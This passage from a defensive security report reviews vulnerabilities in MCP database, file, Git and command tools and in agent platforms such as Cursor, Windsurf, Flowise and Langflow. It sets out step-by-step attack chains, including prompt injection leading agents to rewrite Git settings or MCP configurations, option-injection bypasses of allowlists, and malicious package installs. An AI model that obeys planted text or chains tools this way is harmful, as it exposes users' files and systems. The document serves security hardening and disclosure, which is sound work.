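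The table compares four methods, and a combination of two of them, on PostgreSQL. The comparison is for a database library that accepts several statements at once unless the method prevents it.

| Method | One write | A read, then a write | A read, the end of the transaction, then a write | A `SELECT` that changes a setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First word must be `SELECT` | Blocked | Gets through | Gets through | Gets through |
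| Read-only transaction | Blocked | Blocked | Gets through | Gets through |
| Single statement only | Gets through | Blocked | Blocked | Gets through |
| Read-only transaction and single statement | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Gets through |
| Database role that cannot write | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Gets through |

#### Checking the first word

A program that checks only the first word of a query can miss commands later in the text, which the database will also run. OSV's *CVE-2025-59333*, an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes this flaw in another vendor's server for PostgreSQL and other databases. The server required a query to start with `SELECT` but passed it to a library that would also run anything after the first semicolon.

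Checking more of the text helps, but the check has to cover everything the database can do. Sawicki's *CVE-2026-48774* describes a read-only tool in ProxySQL, which sits between applications and their databases. The tool compared the whole query with a list of forbidden terms, but the list was weak and the connection accepted several statements in one query, so a write could follow a harmless read.

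Amazon Web Services (AWS) had a similar problem with a longer list of blocked terms. AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) reports that an attacker could get past the read-only filter of its PostgreSQL server by placing SQL in content that a legitimate user then submitted. HOL's *CVE-2026-85787* traces the flaw to gaps in the list. For example, the filter blocked the command `SET`, which changes a setting, but not the function `set_config`, which does the same from inside a `SELECT`. The filter looked for "set" as a separate word, so it missed the longer name. The shop's row-level rule has the same weakness because it depends on the setting `shop.customer_id`. AWS released the repair in June 2026 and published its bulletin in September. HOL does not claim that anyone had exploited the flaw. Five days after that bulletin, AWS's *CVE-2026-85788* (2026) disclosed that comments placed inside a statement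 could defeat the read-only check in its MySQL server.

A parser, which works out the grammatical structure of a query, is harder to get around than a list of words, but it can still have gaps. Forkast reports a flaw in a PostgreSQL server whose restricted mode parses each query and checks the functions it calls. The server did not check functions in the `FROM` clause, the part of a query that normally names the tables, so a single valid `SELECT` could read files on the database machine, including passwords and keys. A read-only transaction wouldn't stop this because nothing is written. PostgreSQL itself would block it if the server connected through an ordinary account, because by default only highly privileged accounts may read files that way.

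#### A read-only transaction and a single statement

In a read-only transaction, the database itself rejects writes, however they are worded. But Datadog showed that the submitted text can include the command that ends the transaction, which removes this protection.

Accepting only one statement removes that weakness but doesn't make access read-only, since a single `DELETE` statement can empty a table. The two methods work well together because each blocks attacks that the other allows. The database should enforce the single-statement rule, as in Datadog's patch, because a search for semicolons would also reject harmless text that contains one.

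The combination may not prevent every change, because some PostgreSQL databases have `dblink` installed, a set of functions that open a connection to another database or back to the same one. If the agent's account can use them, a single `SELECT` could make a change through the new connection, where the read-only transaction doesn't apply. AWS blocked these functions in the same update that blocked `set_config`.

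#### A role that cannot write

Of the four methods, only the role blocks every write in the table by itself. The database checks the account's permissions regardless of how the attacker phrased the statement, what came before it, or whether a transaction is open. AWS calls a role with minimal privileges the strongest control for its PostgreSQL server, and says the account's permissions are the effective boundary for the MySQL server. Pedro and colleagues' read-only role also stopped every attack that tried to write to their test database.

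For an agent that only reads, AWS recommends giving its database role permission to connect, to use the relevant schemas (groups of tables) and to read their contents. It also recommends making every transaction under that role read-only. If the developer sets read-only as a default, it is a weaker protection than the limited permissions, because a query can change the default but can't give its account a permission that it lacks.

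SQLite has no roles, but a developer can open the database file in read-only mode or use operating system permissions to stop the agent's account from writing to it. Neither would have helped in Trend Micro's ticket example, because the server had to write to the database to store tickets.

As the last column shows, a role doesn't stop a query from changing settings for its own connection. Closing the connection after each call keeps such a change from affecting other users, but the change can still affect the query that made it.

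### Flaws in the database itself

A database role limits what a user can do only if the database enforces it correctly. PostgreSQL's *CVE-2026-14680* (2026) describes a flaw, fixed in August 2026, that let any database user run code on the database machine with the rights of the account that runs PostgreSQL. An attacker with those rights can bypass the role and change the data files directly.

The Hacker News' *Researcher Demonstrates Database RCE Exploits Affecting PostgreSQL, MySQL and Oracle* (2026) reports further attacks of this kind, which Zheng Yu of the security company Depthfirst published in November 2026. He ran code on PostgreSQL, MySQL and ClickHouse servers through accounts with very few permissions. Yu argues that SQL permissions control which tables an account can use, but not the large body of C and C++ code that the database runs to process a query. A memory management error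 in that code can give an attacker control of the server, even through an account that can't read any of the application's tables.

The vendors have fixed all these flaws. Nobody has independently reproduced the full attacks, and there is no sign that anyone has used them outside a test. To use one against an agent, an attacker would also have to get the model to pass on precisely constructed SQL, or reach the tool's server directly.

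Severity ratings can be misleading here too. Oracle, which owns MySQL, rates the MySQL flaw as requiring high privileges, but Yu exploited it with an account that could only create temporary tables.

Yu's PostgreSQL attack relied on the right to create temporary objects. PostgreSQL grants this right by default, but an agent that only reads data rarely needs it, so a developer can remove it from the role. Running each query as a single statement in a read-only transaction should also block this step, since PostgreSQL doesn't let queries create tables there. The weaker methods are therefore worth keeping even when the role already prevents ordinary writes, but only an update repairs the flaw.

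## Vulnerability reports on file and repository tools

A PostgreSQL role can stop a write that the MCP server's own checks missed. File tools often lack this second layer of protection. A file server usually runs under the account of the person who installed it, so the operating system lets it open far more than the one folder the agent needs. Only the server's code then keeps the agent in that folder, by checking each path before opening it.

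### How a path check fails

The shop's `read_file` tool should open only documents in `/srv/shop/docs`. Suppose its developer starts with a simple check and improves it whenever somebody finds a way past it:

| Check | What still gets through |
|---|---|
| The path must begin with `/srv/shop/docs` | `/srv/shop/docs/../notes.txt`, because the two dots lead up a level |
| The same, after working out the dots | `/srv/shop/docs-private/wages.txt`, because the name of this sibling folder begins with the same characters |
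| The same, comparing whole folder names | `/srv/shop/docs/latest.txt`, if it is a symbolic link to a file elsewhere |
| The same, after following links | A document that somebody replaces with a link between the check and the opening of the file |

The first two attacks need only a path, which a stranger could put in a ticket in the hope that the model uses it. The other two need someone who can change the folder's contents, such as a person with an account on the server or anyone who contributes to a folder that the shop copies from elsewhere. The agent could also make the change itself if another of its tools can create links.

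### Two flaws in Anthropic's filesystem server

Anthropic's reference filesystem server lets an agent read, write and list files in folders the user has chosen. *EscapeRoute*, Beber's report for the security company Cymulate, describes two flaws in the server.

In CVE-2025-53110, the server resolved any ".." in a path but then checked only whether the result began with the allowed folder's path. A sibling folder whose name started with the allowed folder's name therefore passed the check. An attacker gains nothing from this flaw unless such a folder exists or they can create one.

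CVE-2025-53109 exposed the whole disk. The server did follow symbolic links, and it noticed when one led outside the permitted folder, but its error handling then undid the refusal. In outline, the code did this:

```
try:
    real = real location of path
    if real is outside the permitted folders: raise an error
    return real
if there was any error:
    check that the folder containing path is permitted
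    return path
```

The second half was for new files, which have no real location yet, so the server checked the folder that would contain them. But this half ran after every error, including the one the server raised to refuse a link. The link was in a permitted folder, so it passed, and the server opened the file it pointed to. Beber used this flaw to read the system file that lists who may act as an administrator. Beber also used it to write a settings file that macOS reads at login, which made the computer start a program.

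Beber combined the two flaws by putting the link in a sibling folder. Fixing only the name comparison would not have prevented this kind of access, because links inside permitted folders also allowed it, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025).

The report prints the faulty code, so there is little doubt that the flaws exist. It is weaker evidence that someone without an account on the computer could exploit them. In the demonstration of the link attack, the attacker has such an account, creates the link there and types requests to Claude, which runs on behalf of a more privileged user. Prompt injection could supply the path but could not create the link.

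After the server returned the contents of the forbidden folder, Claude looked up its list of permitted folders, noticed the discrepancy and remarked that it might be a security vulnerability.

Beber reported both flaws on 30 March 2025. Anthropic acknowledged them on 1 May and released the fix, version 2025.7.1, on 1 July. Beber says many users soon adopted it, but gives no figures.

### The same mistakes in other file tools

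The sibling-folder mistake reappeared nine months later in another Anthropic product, its development kit for TypeScript. The kit's memory tool lets a model keep notes in a folder between conversations. OSV's *GHSA-5474-4w2j-mq4c* (2026) reports that the tool compared the beginning of each path with the folder's name but left off the final slash. Without the slash, `/srv/shop/docs` matches the beginning of `/srv/shop/docs-private/`. Version 0.81.0 of the kit fixed this.

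NVD's *CVE-2025-67366 Detail*, an entry in the United States government's vulnerability database, reports that a filesystem server from another developer checked the path before following links instead of after. The server therefore checked the link's own location but read the file the link pointed to.

A server can also have a correct check and fail to use it everywhere. In *iceener/files-stdio-mcp-server*, Eve (2026) tested a small file server on a folder containing a link to another folder outside it. The server refused to read a file through the link, but when Eve searched the permitted folder for a word in that file, it returned the text. The search tool checked only the folder where the search began, not each entry it came to.

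Eve, who signs as an "automated security researcher", published this report a day after notifying the maintainer. The maintainer had not replied, so nobody had yet confirmed the flaw. Eve also examined Anthropic's filesystem server and two others and found that all three check every entry during a search, so the mistake is avoidable and may not be common.

### A check that works

The official MCP development kit for Python includes a function called `safe_join`, which Model Context Protocol's *path_security* documents along with its code. A check on the same lines for the shop would be:

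```
root = real location of /srv/shop/docs

to open the document called name:
    refuse if name is an absolute path or contains a null character
    target = real location of name within root
    refuse unless target is inside root, comparing whole folder names
    open target
```

The program works out the real location of the permitted folder too, because that may itself be a link.

The model supplies only a name within the folder, such as `returns.txt`. The check rejects an absolute path, which starts from the top of the disk, because Python silently discards the folder when a program joins it to an absolute path. It also rejects null characters because the operating system can't handle them in a path and would give an obscure error.

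Refusing every name that contains two dots would be simpler, but it would block harmless names such as `1.0..2.0` and do nothing about links.

A tool that creates files needs an extra step, because a new file has no real location yet. The program can find the nearest existing folder on the path, work out its real location and add the rest of the name. If the name belongs to a link whose target doesn't exist yet, the program has to follow the link, or it may create a file outside the allowed folder. It should treat only a "file not found" error as a sign of a new file and refuse the request after any other error, which would have prevented CVE-2025-53109.

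### What only the operating system can enforce

Even this check has a gap, because the program checks a path and opens it in two separate steps:

```
Server:    returns.txt is an ordinary file inside the folder
Attacker:  replaces returns.txt with a link to /srv/shop/notes.txt
Server:    opens returns.txt and receives the contents of notes.txt
```

Model Context Protocol warns that `safe_join` doesn't catch such a swap. Opening `target` instead of the original path helps, because redirecting a link that the program has already followed no longer has any effect. But `target` is still a file name, so someone can put a different file there.

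Anthropic's Python development kit had the simpler version of this flaw. NVD's *CVE-2026-34452 Detail* explains that one form of its memory tool checked a path's real location but then opened the original path. An attacker could point a link inside the memory folder during the check, then redirect it before the tool opened the path. This required an account on the same computer, permission to write in the memory folder and good timing. The entry rates the flaw as medium severity, and version 0.87.0 fixed it.

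In 2008, IBM researcher Da Silva and co-authors traced such races to the way operating systems let programs work with files. At the time, preventing them completely meant changing the operating system or the functions it offers to programs. Linux has since gained a function, `openat2`, that can check a path and open the file in one step. According to *TOCTOU (Filesystem)*, a glossary entry by the security company Zealynx, the option `RESOLVE_BENEATH` makes Linux open the file only if the path stays inside the chosen folder. This leaves an attacker no gap between the check and the opening.

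Many programming languages don't offer this function directly. A more widely available option, `O_NOFOLLOW`, prevents a program from opening a link, but it checks only the last part of the path, so an attacker could still replace one of the earlier folders with a link. GitHub's *Potential file system race condition* recommends using file descriptors instead of names where possible. A file descriptor is a number that the operating system gives a program for a file it has opened, and it keeps referring to that file even if the name is later changed to point to another one. A program can open a file, check what it has opened and then read from the same descriptor.

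The shop could also run its file server under a separate account that can read only the documents. The operating system would then block access to `notes.txt` even if the path check failed. This also protects against hard links, which are second names for the same file. Following links does not detect them, because neither name points to the other, but the file's permissions apply under both names.

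A separate account suits a company server better than a programmer's laptop, where the agent is supposed to work on the programmer's own files. Zealynx notes that MCP servers on laptops usually run under the programmer's account. A container that includes only the project folder gives similar protection with less inconvenience, but leaves everything in the project exposed.

### Three flaws in Anthropic's Git server

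Git is a program that records the history of a folder of files, usually source code. The folder and its history together are called a repository. Anthropic's reference Git server lets an agent read this history and record new versions.

Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server*, a report by a security company, describes three flaws. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp-Server-Git package* gives the repairs:

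| Flaw | What the server failed to check | Repair | First repaired version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-68145 | Whether the agent was using the repository that the user had chosen | Compares the real locations of the two | 2025.12.18 |
| CVE-2025-68143 | Where the agent created a new repository | Removes the tool for creating one | 2025.9.25 |
| CVE-2025-68144 | Whether a value that should name a version was really an option | Refuses values that start with a dash or name no existing version | 2025.12.18 |

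The user could start the server with a setting meant to limit it to one repository. But each tool call also contained a repository path, and the server used that path without checking it against the setting. An agent meant to work on one project could therefore open any other repository on the computer.

The tool `git_init` extended this to folders that weren't repositories. An attacker could have the agent turn a folder of private keys into a repository and then read the keys with the other Git tools. Cyata points out that this only brings the keys into the text the model reads. To send them out, the attacker would need another tool, such as the shop's `send_message`. The attacker could also remove a file from its folder by recording it on one branch, which is a separate line of history, and switching to another. Git would keep a copy in its records, but programs that needed the file would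 no longer find it.

CVE-2025-68144 is an option injection vulnerability, in which an attacker passes a permitted program an option that makes it do something unintended. The tool `git_diff` compares versions of files, and the model supplies the version to compare. Git treats a value that starts with a dash as an option, and one of its options writes the comparison to a file. An attacker could therefore use a tool meant only to read files to overwrite any file that the server's account could change. The comparison was usually empty, so overwriting a file with it erased the file's contents.

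Checking the repository's path wouldn't have stopped this attack, because the dangerous path was in an argument meant for a version. Passing each argument to Git as a separate item, the usual fix for command injection, wouldn't have stopped it either, because Git would still interpret the value as an option.

Cyata reported the missing path checks on 24 June 2025, and Anthropic closed the report the next day as informative. Anthropic reopened it in July, after Cyata added the option injection and a way to run code, and accepted it on 10 September. Anthropic removed `git_init` that month and committed the remaining fixes on 17 December, the day the three CVE numbers were issued. These separate fixes are one reason accounts give different dates for the repair. NVD's *CVE-2025-68145 Detail* lists 2025.12.17 as the fixed version for one of the flaws, but Cyata advises users to install 2025.12.18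 or later.

The repaired version of the server checked which repository a call named, but it did not properly check the list of files, which was a separate argument. The tool `git_add` selects files for the next recorded version, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-27735* (2026) reports that it accepted names that led out of the repository through parent-directory steps. If the agent then recorded the version and uploaded it, the outside file would be uploaded too. Version 2026.1.14 fixed this.

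In September 2026, OSV's *CVE-2026-85626* (2026) also described option injection in another developer's Git server. Three of the server's tools accepted values that start with a dash, and an attacker could use such values to write files outside the repository.

Cyata says an attacker could trigger the flaws it found by planting instructions in text the agent reads, such as a project's introduction or a web page. That is plausible given the experiments on prompt injection, but Cyata doesn't report how often a model would make the necessary tool calls.

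### How Git and a file tool ran code together

The most serious attack in Cyata's report needed two tools. The Git server had no tool for running a command of the agent's choice, and neither did the filesystem server. Git, however, runs some commands by itself if a repository's settings tell it to. Cyata combined the tools as follows:

1. The agent uses the Git server to create a repository in a folder where it may also write files.
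2. It uses the file tool to change the repository's settings, so that Git will run a command on certain files.
3. It uses the file tool to save a script for that command and a file that the settings apply to.
4. It asks the Git server to add the file to the next version, and Git runs the script.

Cyata first tried a different Git feature, which runs scripts stored in a special folder. This failed because the operating system runs such a script only if the file has execute permission, which the file tools couldn't grant. The method that worked needed only ordinary text files.

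Every file in this attack can be inside the folder where the file tool is allowed to write, so even a perfect path check would allow each write. Adding a file is also an ordinary request for a Git server. The attack does harm because Git treats a file that the agent wrote as an instruction.

Anthropic removed `git_init`, so the agent can no longer create the repository this way. But if the permitted folder already contains a repository, the file tool may still be able to change its settings directly. Uninstalling the filesystem server may not help either. Cyata notes that programming tools such as Cursor and GitHub Copilot can write files themselves, although some have become more restrictive since the research.

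### One set of limits for all the tools

Suppose the shop keeps the history of its documents in Git and lets its staff agent edit them. Git stores its settings and records in a folder named `.git`. The shop could set these limits:

| Location | File tool may read | File tool may write | Git tool may use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents in `/srv/shop/docs` | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| `/srv/shop/docs/.git` | No | No | Yes |
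| `/srv/shop/docs-private` | No | No | No |

A single list of permitted folders can't express the restriction in the second row, because `.git` is inside a folder that the file tool may otherwise change. The shop therefore has to decide separately what each tool may read and write, and look for any file that one tool can write and that controls how another program behaves. The file tool also has to refuse to create a new `.git` folder elsewhere, and the Git tool should accept only the one repository the shop has chosen.

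Read access needs the same attention, because the Git tool can leak a private file even if the agent has no mail tool. Uploading a repository sends its contents to another computer. The address of that computer matters as much as the recipient of an email, so the shop should fix it in advance.

The person who installed the servers together arguably bears some of the responsibility, since each server did roughly what its documentation described. The developer of a file server can't know which other servers an agent will use, and MCP is designed to give a server little information about the rest of the system. But someone installing two official servers is unlikely to know that Git can run commands from a settings file. Cyata recommends reviewing which servers run together and watching for unexpected `.git` folders. File tools would also be safer if they refused writes to `.git` unless the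 user explicitly allowed them.

### A permitted file for the wrong customer

Path checks keep an agent inside a folder, but they don't determine which files in that folder it should open for a particular person. Suppose the shop also stores invoices in its documents folder, and customer 78 writes a ticket that gets the agent to open this file:

```
/srv/shop/docs/customers/77/invoice.pdf
```

The shop has let the model choose whose invoice to open, just as it let the model choose who receives an email. `safe_join` and `openat2` would both allow the path, because it has no parent-directory steps, the file is not a link, and nobody swaps it. A separate account for the file server wouldn't help, because the agent needs access to every customer's invoices at some point.

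The shop can take that decision away from the model by choosing the permitted folder for each ticket. The program gets the customer's number from the login and, for customer 78, uses `/srv/shop/docs/customers/78` as the root for the path check. The agent can then open only that customer's files. A second permitted folder could contain documents for everyone, such as the returns policy.

This makes an accurate path check even more important. `/srv/shop/docs/customers/77` starts with `/srv/shop/docs/customers/7`, so the sibling-folder mistake would let customer 7 read the invoices of customer 77 and of every other customer whose number starts with 7.

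Separate folders keep customers' data apart only if each file belongs to one customer. A spreadsheet of the week's refunds has many customers' details, and a path check can only allow or refuse the whole file. The shop would do better to keep such data in the database, where a row-level rule can limit the agent to one customer's refunds.

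## Vulnerability reports on tools that run commands

A row-level rule or a path check protects very little if the agent can also run commands under an account with broad access, because a command can reach the same data without using the other tools.

The shop's developers gave the agent `run_command` on purpose. Most vulnerability reports describe software that was meant to do something narrower, such as tap a screen or search for files, but that somebody found a way to run commands through. Security researchers call this remote code execution, which means that an attacker can run code of their choice on somebody else's computer.

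Attackers have four main routes. They can insert shell syntax into an argument, pass a dangerous option to a permitted program, get the agent to write a file that another program later runs, or change the command that starts a tool server.

Researchers were finding such flaws in LLM software before MCP existed. Liu, Deng and colleagues built LLMSmith, which *LLM in the Middle* (2025) describes as a static analysis tool, one that looks for flaws in source code without running it. *A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* (2023) gives results from an early version of their study. They found 13 flaws in six frameworks for building LLM applications. Twelve allowed code execution, and one let an attacker read and write any file. Of the 51 finished applications they tested, 17 were vulnerable, 16 to code execution and one to SQL injection. An attacker could exploit these flaws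 through prompt injection. The study later grew to cover 11 frameworks. The frameworks have since changed so much that its figures are mainly of historical interest.

### Shell syntax in a screen coordinate

The iOS Simulator MCP Server lets an agent test iPhone apps on a simulated phone. Its tool `ui_tap` touches the screen at a chosen point. The model supplies the two coordinates, the length of the tap and the identifier of the simulated phone.

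According to Debian's *CVE-2025-52573*, the server joined these values into a line of text and passed it to `exec`, a function that runs text as a shell command. A semicolon in a coordinate could therefore end the intended command and start another. An attacker could use prompt injection to make the model supply such a coordinate, and a person approving tool calls might not look closely at a tap on a simulated screen.

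CIRCL's *CVE-2025-52573 (GCVE-0-2025-52573)* (2025) lists 26 June 2025 as the date of the public record and links to version 1.3.3, which fixes the flaw. Wiz's *CVE-2025-52573* rates the flaw's severity as medium (6.0), although a successful attacker could run any command that the server's account permits.

Running the program directly with a list of arguments, instead of through a shell, is the usual fix for command injection and works here. A strict type check would also help, because coordinates must be numbers and so can't contain a semicolon.

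### Permitted programs with dangerous options

Many coding agents can run certain commands, such as those that search for text or display a project's history, without asking the user. The agent program checks that each command's name is on an allowlist and then runs the command without a shell, so a semicolon can't start a second command. But it often doesn't check the options that follow the name.

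*Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* (2025), a report by the security company Trail of Bits, describes option injection in three popular agents. One of them could run `go test`, which tests Go programs and has an option to run the tests through another program. Trail of Bits gave the agent a made-up reason to use that option with the shell as the other program. `go test` was on the allowlist, so it was able to run and start the shell, which was not on the list. The shell then downloaded and ran a script.

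Another agent had better protection. It blocked well-known dangerous options and asked the user before creating a file. However, it did not check the options of `git show`, which displays a recorded version of a project, or of ripgrep, which searches files for text. The attack took two calls:

1. The agent ran `git show` with options that set the text of the output and saved it to a file. The text was a command, written in codes that resembled Git's ordinary formatting codes.
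2. The agent ran ripgrep with an option that passes each file through another program before the search. Trail of Bits named the shell as that program, so the shell ran the saved command.

The last agent gave the model a separate tool for each task instead of letting it write commands. Each tool's code built the command from the model's arguments. The file search tool inserted the model's search term into a command for `fd`, a program that finds files by name. If the term started with a dash, `fd` treated it as an option, and one `fd` option runs a program on every file found. Trail of Bits had the agent create a Python file and then "search" for a term that made `fd` run it. Anthropic's Git server had the same kind of flaw in `git_diff`, since repaired.

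Many programs accept two dashes as a separator, after which they treat everything as an ordinary value:

```
Vulnerable:  fd [term] .
Repaired:    fd -- [term] .
```

Trail of Bits recommends putting this separator before any value that comes from the model. It works when a developer writes the rest of the command, but not when the model also chooses the options. Some programs also use the separator for something else. Git treats whatever follows it as a file name, so it would not have worked for `git_diff`, which needs the name of a version.

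Trail of Bits did not name the three products because it was still coordinating disclosure with their makers, so readers can't check the claims or find out whether the makers have fixed the flaws. The testers typed their prompts directly to the agents. Trail of Bits says the same prompts also work inside code comments, repositories and logs, but gives no success rates.

### Files that run later

A coding agent has to write files, and some files determine which programs run. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, keeps a list of MCP servers in a configuration file. Each entry contains the command that starts the server. Cantina, a security company, describes a flaw that Cursor disclosed in this arrangement:

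1. The agent reads text from an attacker.
2. The text leads it to add an entry to the list of MCP servers.
3. Cursor tries to start the new server, and so runs the attacker's command.

The agent never calls a command tool, so the program that checks its tool calls detects only an edit to a text file. Cursor fixed this by requiring the user's approval before the agent writes to such files. Cyata's attack on the Git server worked similarly, but used Git's settings instead of the list of servers.

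OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, published in April 2026, reports a related flaw in Windsurf, another code editor. The victim visits the attacker's website and copies a prompt that looks legitimate. When Windsurf contacts the site, it receives different content with a malicious instruction. It then edits its MCP configuration without showing the user the change, and runs the new command without asking for approval. OX Security calls this a "zero-click" attack, although the victim does have to copy the prompt.

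Protecting the list of servers may not be enough. Cymulate's *When AI Tools Become the Backdoor* describes an attack on Cursor CLI, the command-line version of Cursor. Its file tool could create executable programs as well as text files. When the user entered a prompt, Cursor CLI looked for a helper program called `npx.exe` and could run a copy from the project's folder. An attacker could have the agent save a malicious program there under that name, and Cursor CLI could then run it at the next prompt. Neither step needed approval or changed the MCP configuration.

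The harmful file can also come from outside. NVIDIA reports that Cursor's safeguards blocked a direct attempt to inject commands through a GitHub issue, a public report of a problem with a project. But the same agent installed a malicious Python package from a pull request, a proposed change to the project, and the installation ran code hidden in the package. Coding agents routinely install packages, so a rule against suspicious commands can easily miss this attack.

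Such attacks still work on newer models. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes an exploit against two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, running models that included Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The user only has to ask the agent to assess the code of a third-party library, and injected text leads the agent to run the attacker's code. The exploit shows that the attack is possible with these models, but not how often it would succeed against a user who doesn't choose the attacker's library.

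### The command that starts a tool server

An MCP server can run on the same computer as the agent. The host starts it as a separate program and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output, the channels that command-line programs use for text. The MCP documentation calls this the stdio transport. A developer tells the host how to start the server with a setting such as:

```json
{"command": "python", "args": ["stock_server.py"]}
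```

The official development kits run whatever program this setting specifies. According to Cantina, the TypeScript kit does so without a shell, but someone who can change the setting can still choose which program runs.

OX Security found several products, starting with GPT Researcher, that let users enter a command to start their own MCP server. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* recounts that any command entered in GPT Researcher ran on the product's server. If the command did not start an MCP server, the user received an error message, but only after the command had run. A host can't prevent this by checking whether a program is an MCP server, because it has to start the program to find out.

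Letta, a platform for building agents, seemed to offer only connections to servers on the web, but the code behind its web page also accepted the stdio setting. OX Security intercepted its own request to test a connection, changed the type to stdio and ran a command on Letta's production servers. OX Security lists a flaw of the same type in DocsGPT, CVE-2026-26015, as patched. It also lists a patched flaw in LiteLLM that let a logged-in user submit a configuration containing a command.

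#### The allowlist in Flowise

The developers of Flowise, another tool for building agents, knew about this risk, so they allowed only certain programs in the start command and removed special characters. One permitted program was `npx`, which downloads and runs JavaScript packages and has an option to run a whole command given as text. OX Security used that option to start a forbidden program. The command passed Flowise's checks because `npx` was permitted and the command needed no special characters. OX Security reports a similar bypass in Upsonic (CVE-2026-30625).

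Flowise could block that option, but `npx` is made to run packages, and an attacker can publish a package. Allowing `python` creates the same problem, because it can run any Python code the attacker supplies. Developers write many MCP servers in Python or JavaScript, so a list of programs that can start these servers will probably include some that can run almost anything.

Fixing the whole command is safer than listing the allowed program names. Cantina recommends a catalogue in which the user selects an approved server by its identifier and the platform looks up the command. For a stock server, the user would submit only the word "stock", and a developer would already have written the program name, the file and the options. The drawback, as with the menu of prepared database queries, is that users are limited to the approved choices.

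### Anthropic's reply to OX Security

OX Security argues that the flaw is in MCP itself, because the official kits run any command without checking it or warning the developer. It asked Anthropic to change the kits, but Anthropic declined. According to ITPro, Anthropic replied that this was expected behaviour and not a valid vulnerability, since the user must explicitly permit the file change. LangChain, whose adapter passes the setting on to Anthropic's code, also called the behaviour expected. Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with stdio adapters.

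Anthropic has a good argument about the kits. The stdio transport is meant to start a program, and most programming languages have a function that does the same. If a developer connects such a function to a public web form, the mistake is in the web form. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* says that a malicious local server can run code as soon as somebody starts it, and warns that the stdio transport "is not a sandbox". SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* notes that GitHub's installation was an exception in OX Security's tests, so developers can use the same protocol safely.

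But the reply about user permission applies only to some cases, such as an editor that shows its user a proposed change to a configuration file. OX Security lists Windsurf, Cursor, Claude Code and several other coding tools as vulnerable, but says that only Windsurf could be exploited without any user interaction, so users of the other tools had some chance to stop the attack. On Letta's website, the attacker submitted the command in a web request, so nobody at Letta edited a file or had a chance to refuse.

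Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* requires a host that offers one-click installation of local servers to show the exact command with all its arguments, warn that it is dangerous and wait for explicit approval. The development kit can't check whether the host has done this, so it runs the command either way. Asking the user for approval is pointless if the host is a web service and the user is the attacker.

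OX Security proposed several changes, including a setting called `allow_unsafe_command_execution`, which a developer would have to switch on before the kit accepted arbitrary commands. This would take little effort and would draw attention to the risk, though some developers would switch it on without thinking. OX Security also proposed an allowlist of commands in the official kits. This would stop the simplest attacks, but OX Security's own bypass of Flowise shows that a list of program names guarantees little. An allowlist of complete commands would work better, but only the developer of each product knows what it should contain.

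The flaws are mainly in products that accept a start command from people who shouldn't control it, and the kits make that mistake easy. Safer defaults helped to make SQL injection rare, so it is reasonable to expect Anthropic to provide them here too. Kale (2026), a developer of agent systems, says in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the protocol has since moved in the other direction, with the July 2026 revision leaving more of the enforcement to developers.

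OX Security's estimates of scale are less convincing than its demonstrations. It cites over 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances, figures that Infosecurity Magazine's *Systemic Flaw in MCP Protocol Could Expose 150 Million Downloads* repeats. A download doesn't show that a program lets outsiders choose a command, which the attack requires. Three of the ten entries in OX Security's list of vulnerabilities are marked as patched, and two products share a CVE number, so the list doesn't support SecurityWeek's statement that vendors had patched more than ten. OX Security also ran commands on six live platforms, which is much stronger evidence because it shows that working businesses had let outsiders choose commands.

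OX Security also got a harmless test entry into nine of 11 directories of MCP servers. This points to poor vetting, which is a separate problem because someone who installs a malicious server from a directory runs it with exactly the command they approved.

### Attacks on Langflow

Langflow, owned by IBM, is a web application for building agents by connecting components on the screen. OX Security found that Langflow's settings page accepted a start command for an MCP server and that any visitor could obtain the session token needed to submit one. OX Security counted over 915 Langflow installations reachable from the internet.

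To exploit a flaw that needs no login, an attacker sends a request straight to the web application, which runs the command without a model reading anything. This is not prompt injection, so a better-trained model or an injection detector would not stop it. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly divides a collection of 116 vulnerabilities into those that involve the model and those in the software around it. News reports about "AI agent flaws" often mix the two kinds, which need different repairs.

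Unlike most of the software in these reports, Langflow has flaws that attackers have repeatedly exploited. Help Net Security's *RCE flaw in tool for building AI agents exploited by attackers (CVE-2025-3248)* (2025) describes a function meant to check a user's code that also ran it, without requiring a login. The developers fixed it in March 2025. Two researchers published working attacks in April, and within two days decoy servers were recording scans for the flaw, some of which tried to fetch a file of passwords. The US cybersecurity agency CISA then confirmed that attackers were exploiting the flaw.

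Help Net Security's *Attackers using Langflow flaw for credential harvesting (CVE-2026-55255)* (2026) reports on an attacker whom the security company Sysdig observed in June 2026. The attacker used two flaws against the same installation:

- CVE-2026-33017 allowed code execution and could work without a login. The attacker put most of the effort into this one.
- CVE-2026-55255 let a logged-in user run another user's agent by supplying its identifier, because Langflow did not check who owned it.

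The second flaw, a missing ownership check, let the attacker take over other users' agents. The attacker then prompted the agents for their API keys, which are passwords that programs use for online services. Sysdig says the attacker wanted keys for model providers, cloud services and databases.

These incidents show that criminals attack exposed agent software, but they are not evidence that criminals commonly take over command tools by planting text for a model to read.

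Langflow's later flaws show how hard it is to restrict software built to run its users' code. IBM's *Security Bulletin* on Langflow's Python component describes an allowlist that by default permitted only Python's `math` module. But it left Python's built-in functions available, and those can open files and import any other module. By default, Langflow also logged visitors in automatically with administrator rights, so anyone who could reach the installation could use the component. IBM reports another flaw in which Langflow enforced an administrators-only rule in one part of its web interface but not in another part that accepted the same code.

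IBM has treated the start command in Langflow as a problem to fix. It says in a bulletin that insufficient checks on MCP server configuration could allow command execution, and AhnLab's *Langflow OSS Security Update Advisory* lists version 1.11.0 as the fix for a flaw that let attackers create MCP configurations of their choice. More records followed in October 2026 from the security company Pentest-Tools. *Langflow 1.8.3 and 1.9.0* describes how a logged-in user can execute commands through the start command. *Langflow OSS &lt;=1.12.2* covers a code-execution flaw that needs no login, and *IBM Langflow OSS* lists another code-execution flaw, CVE-2026-107328, published on 29 October.

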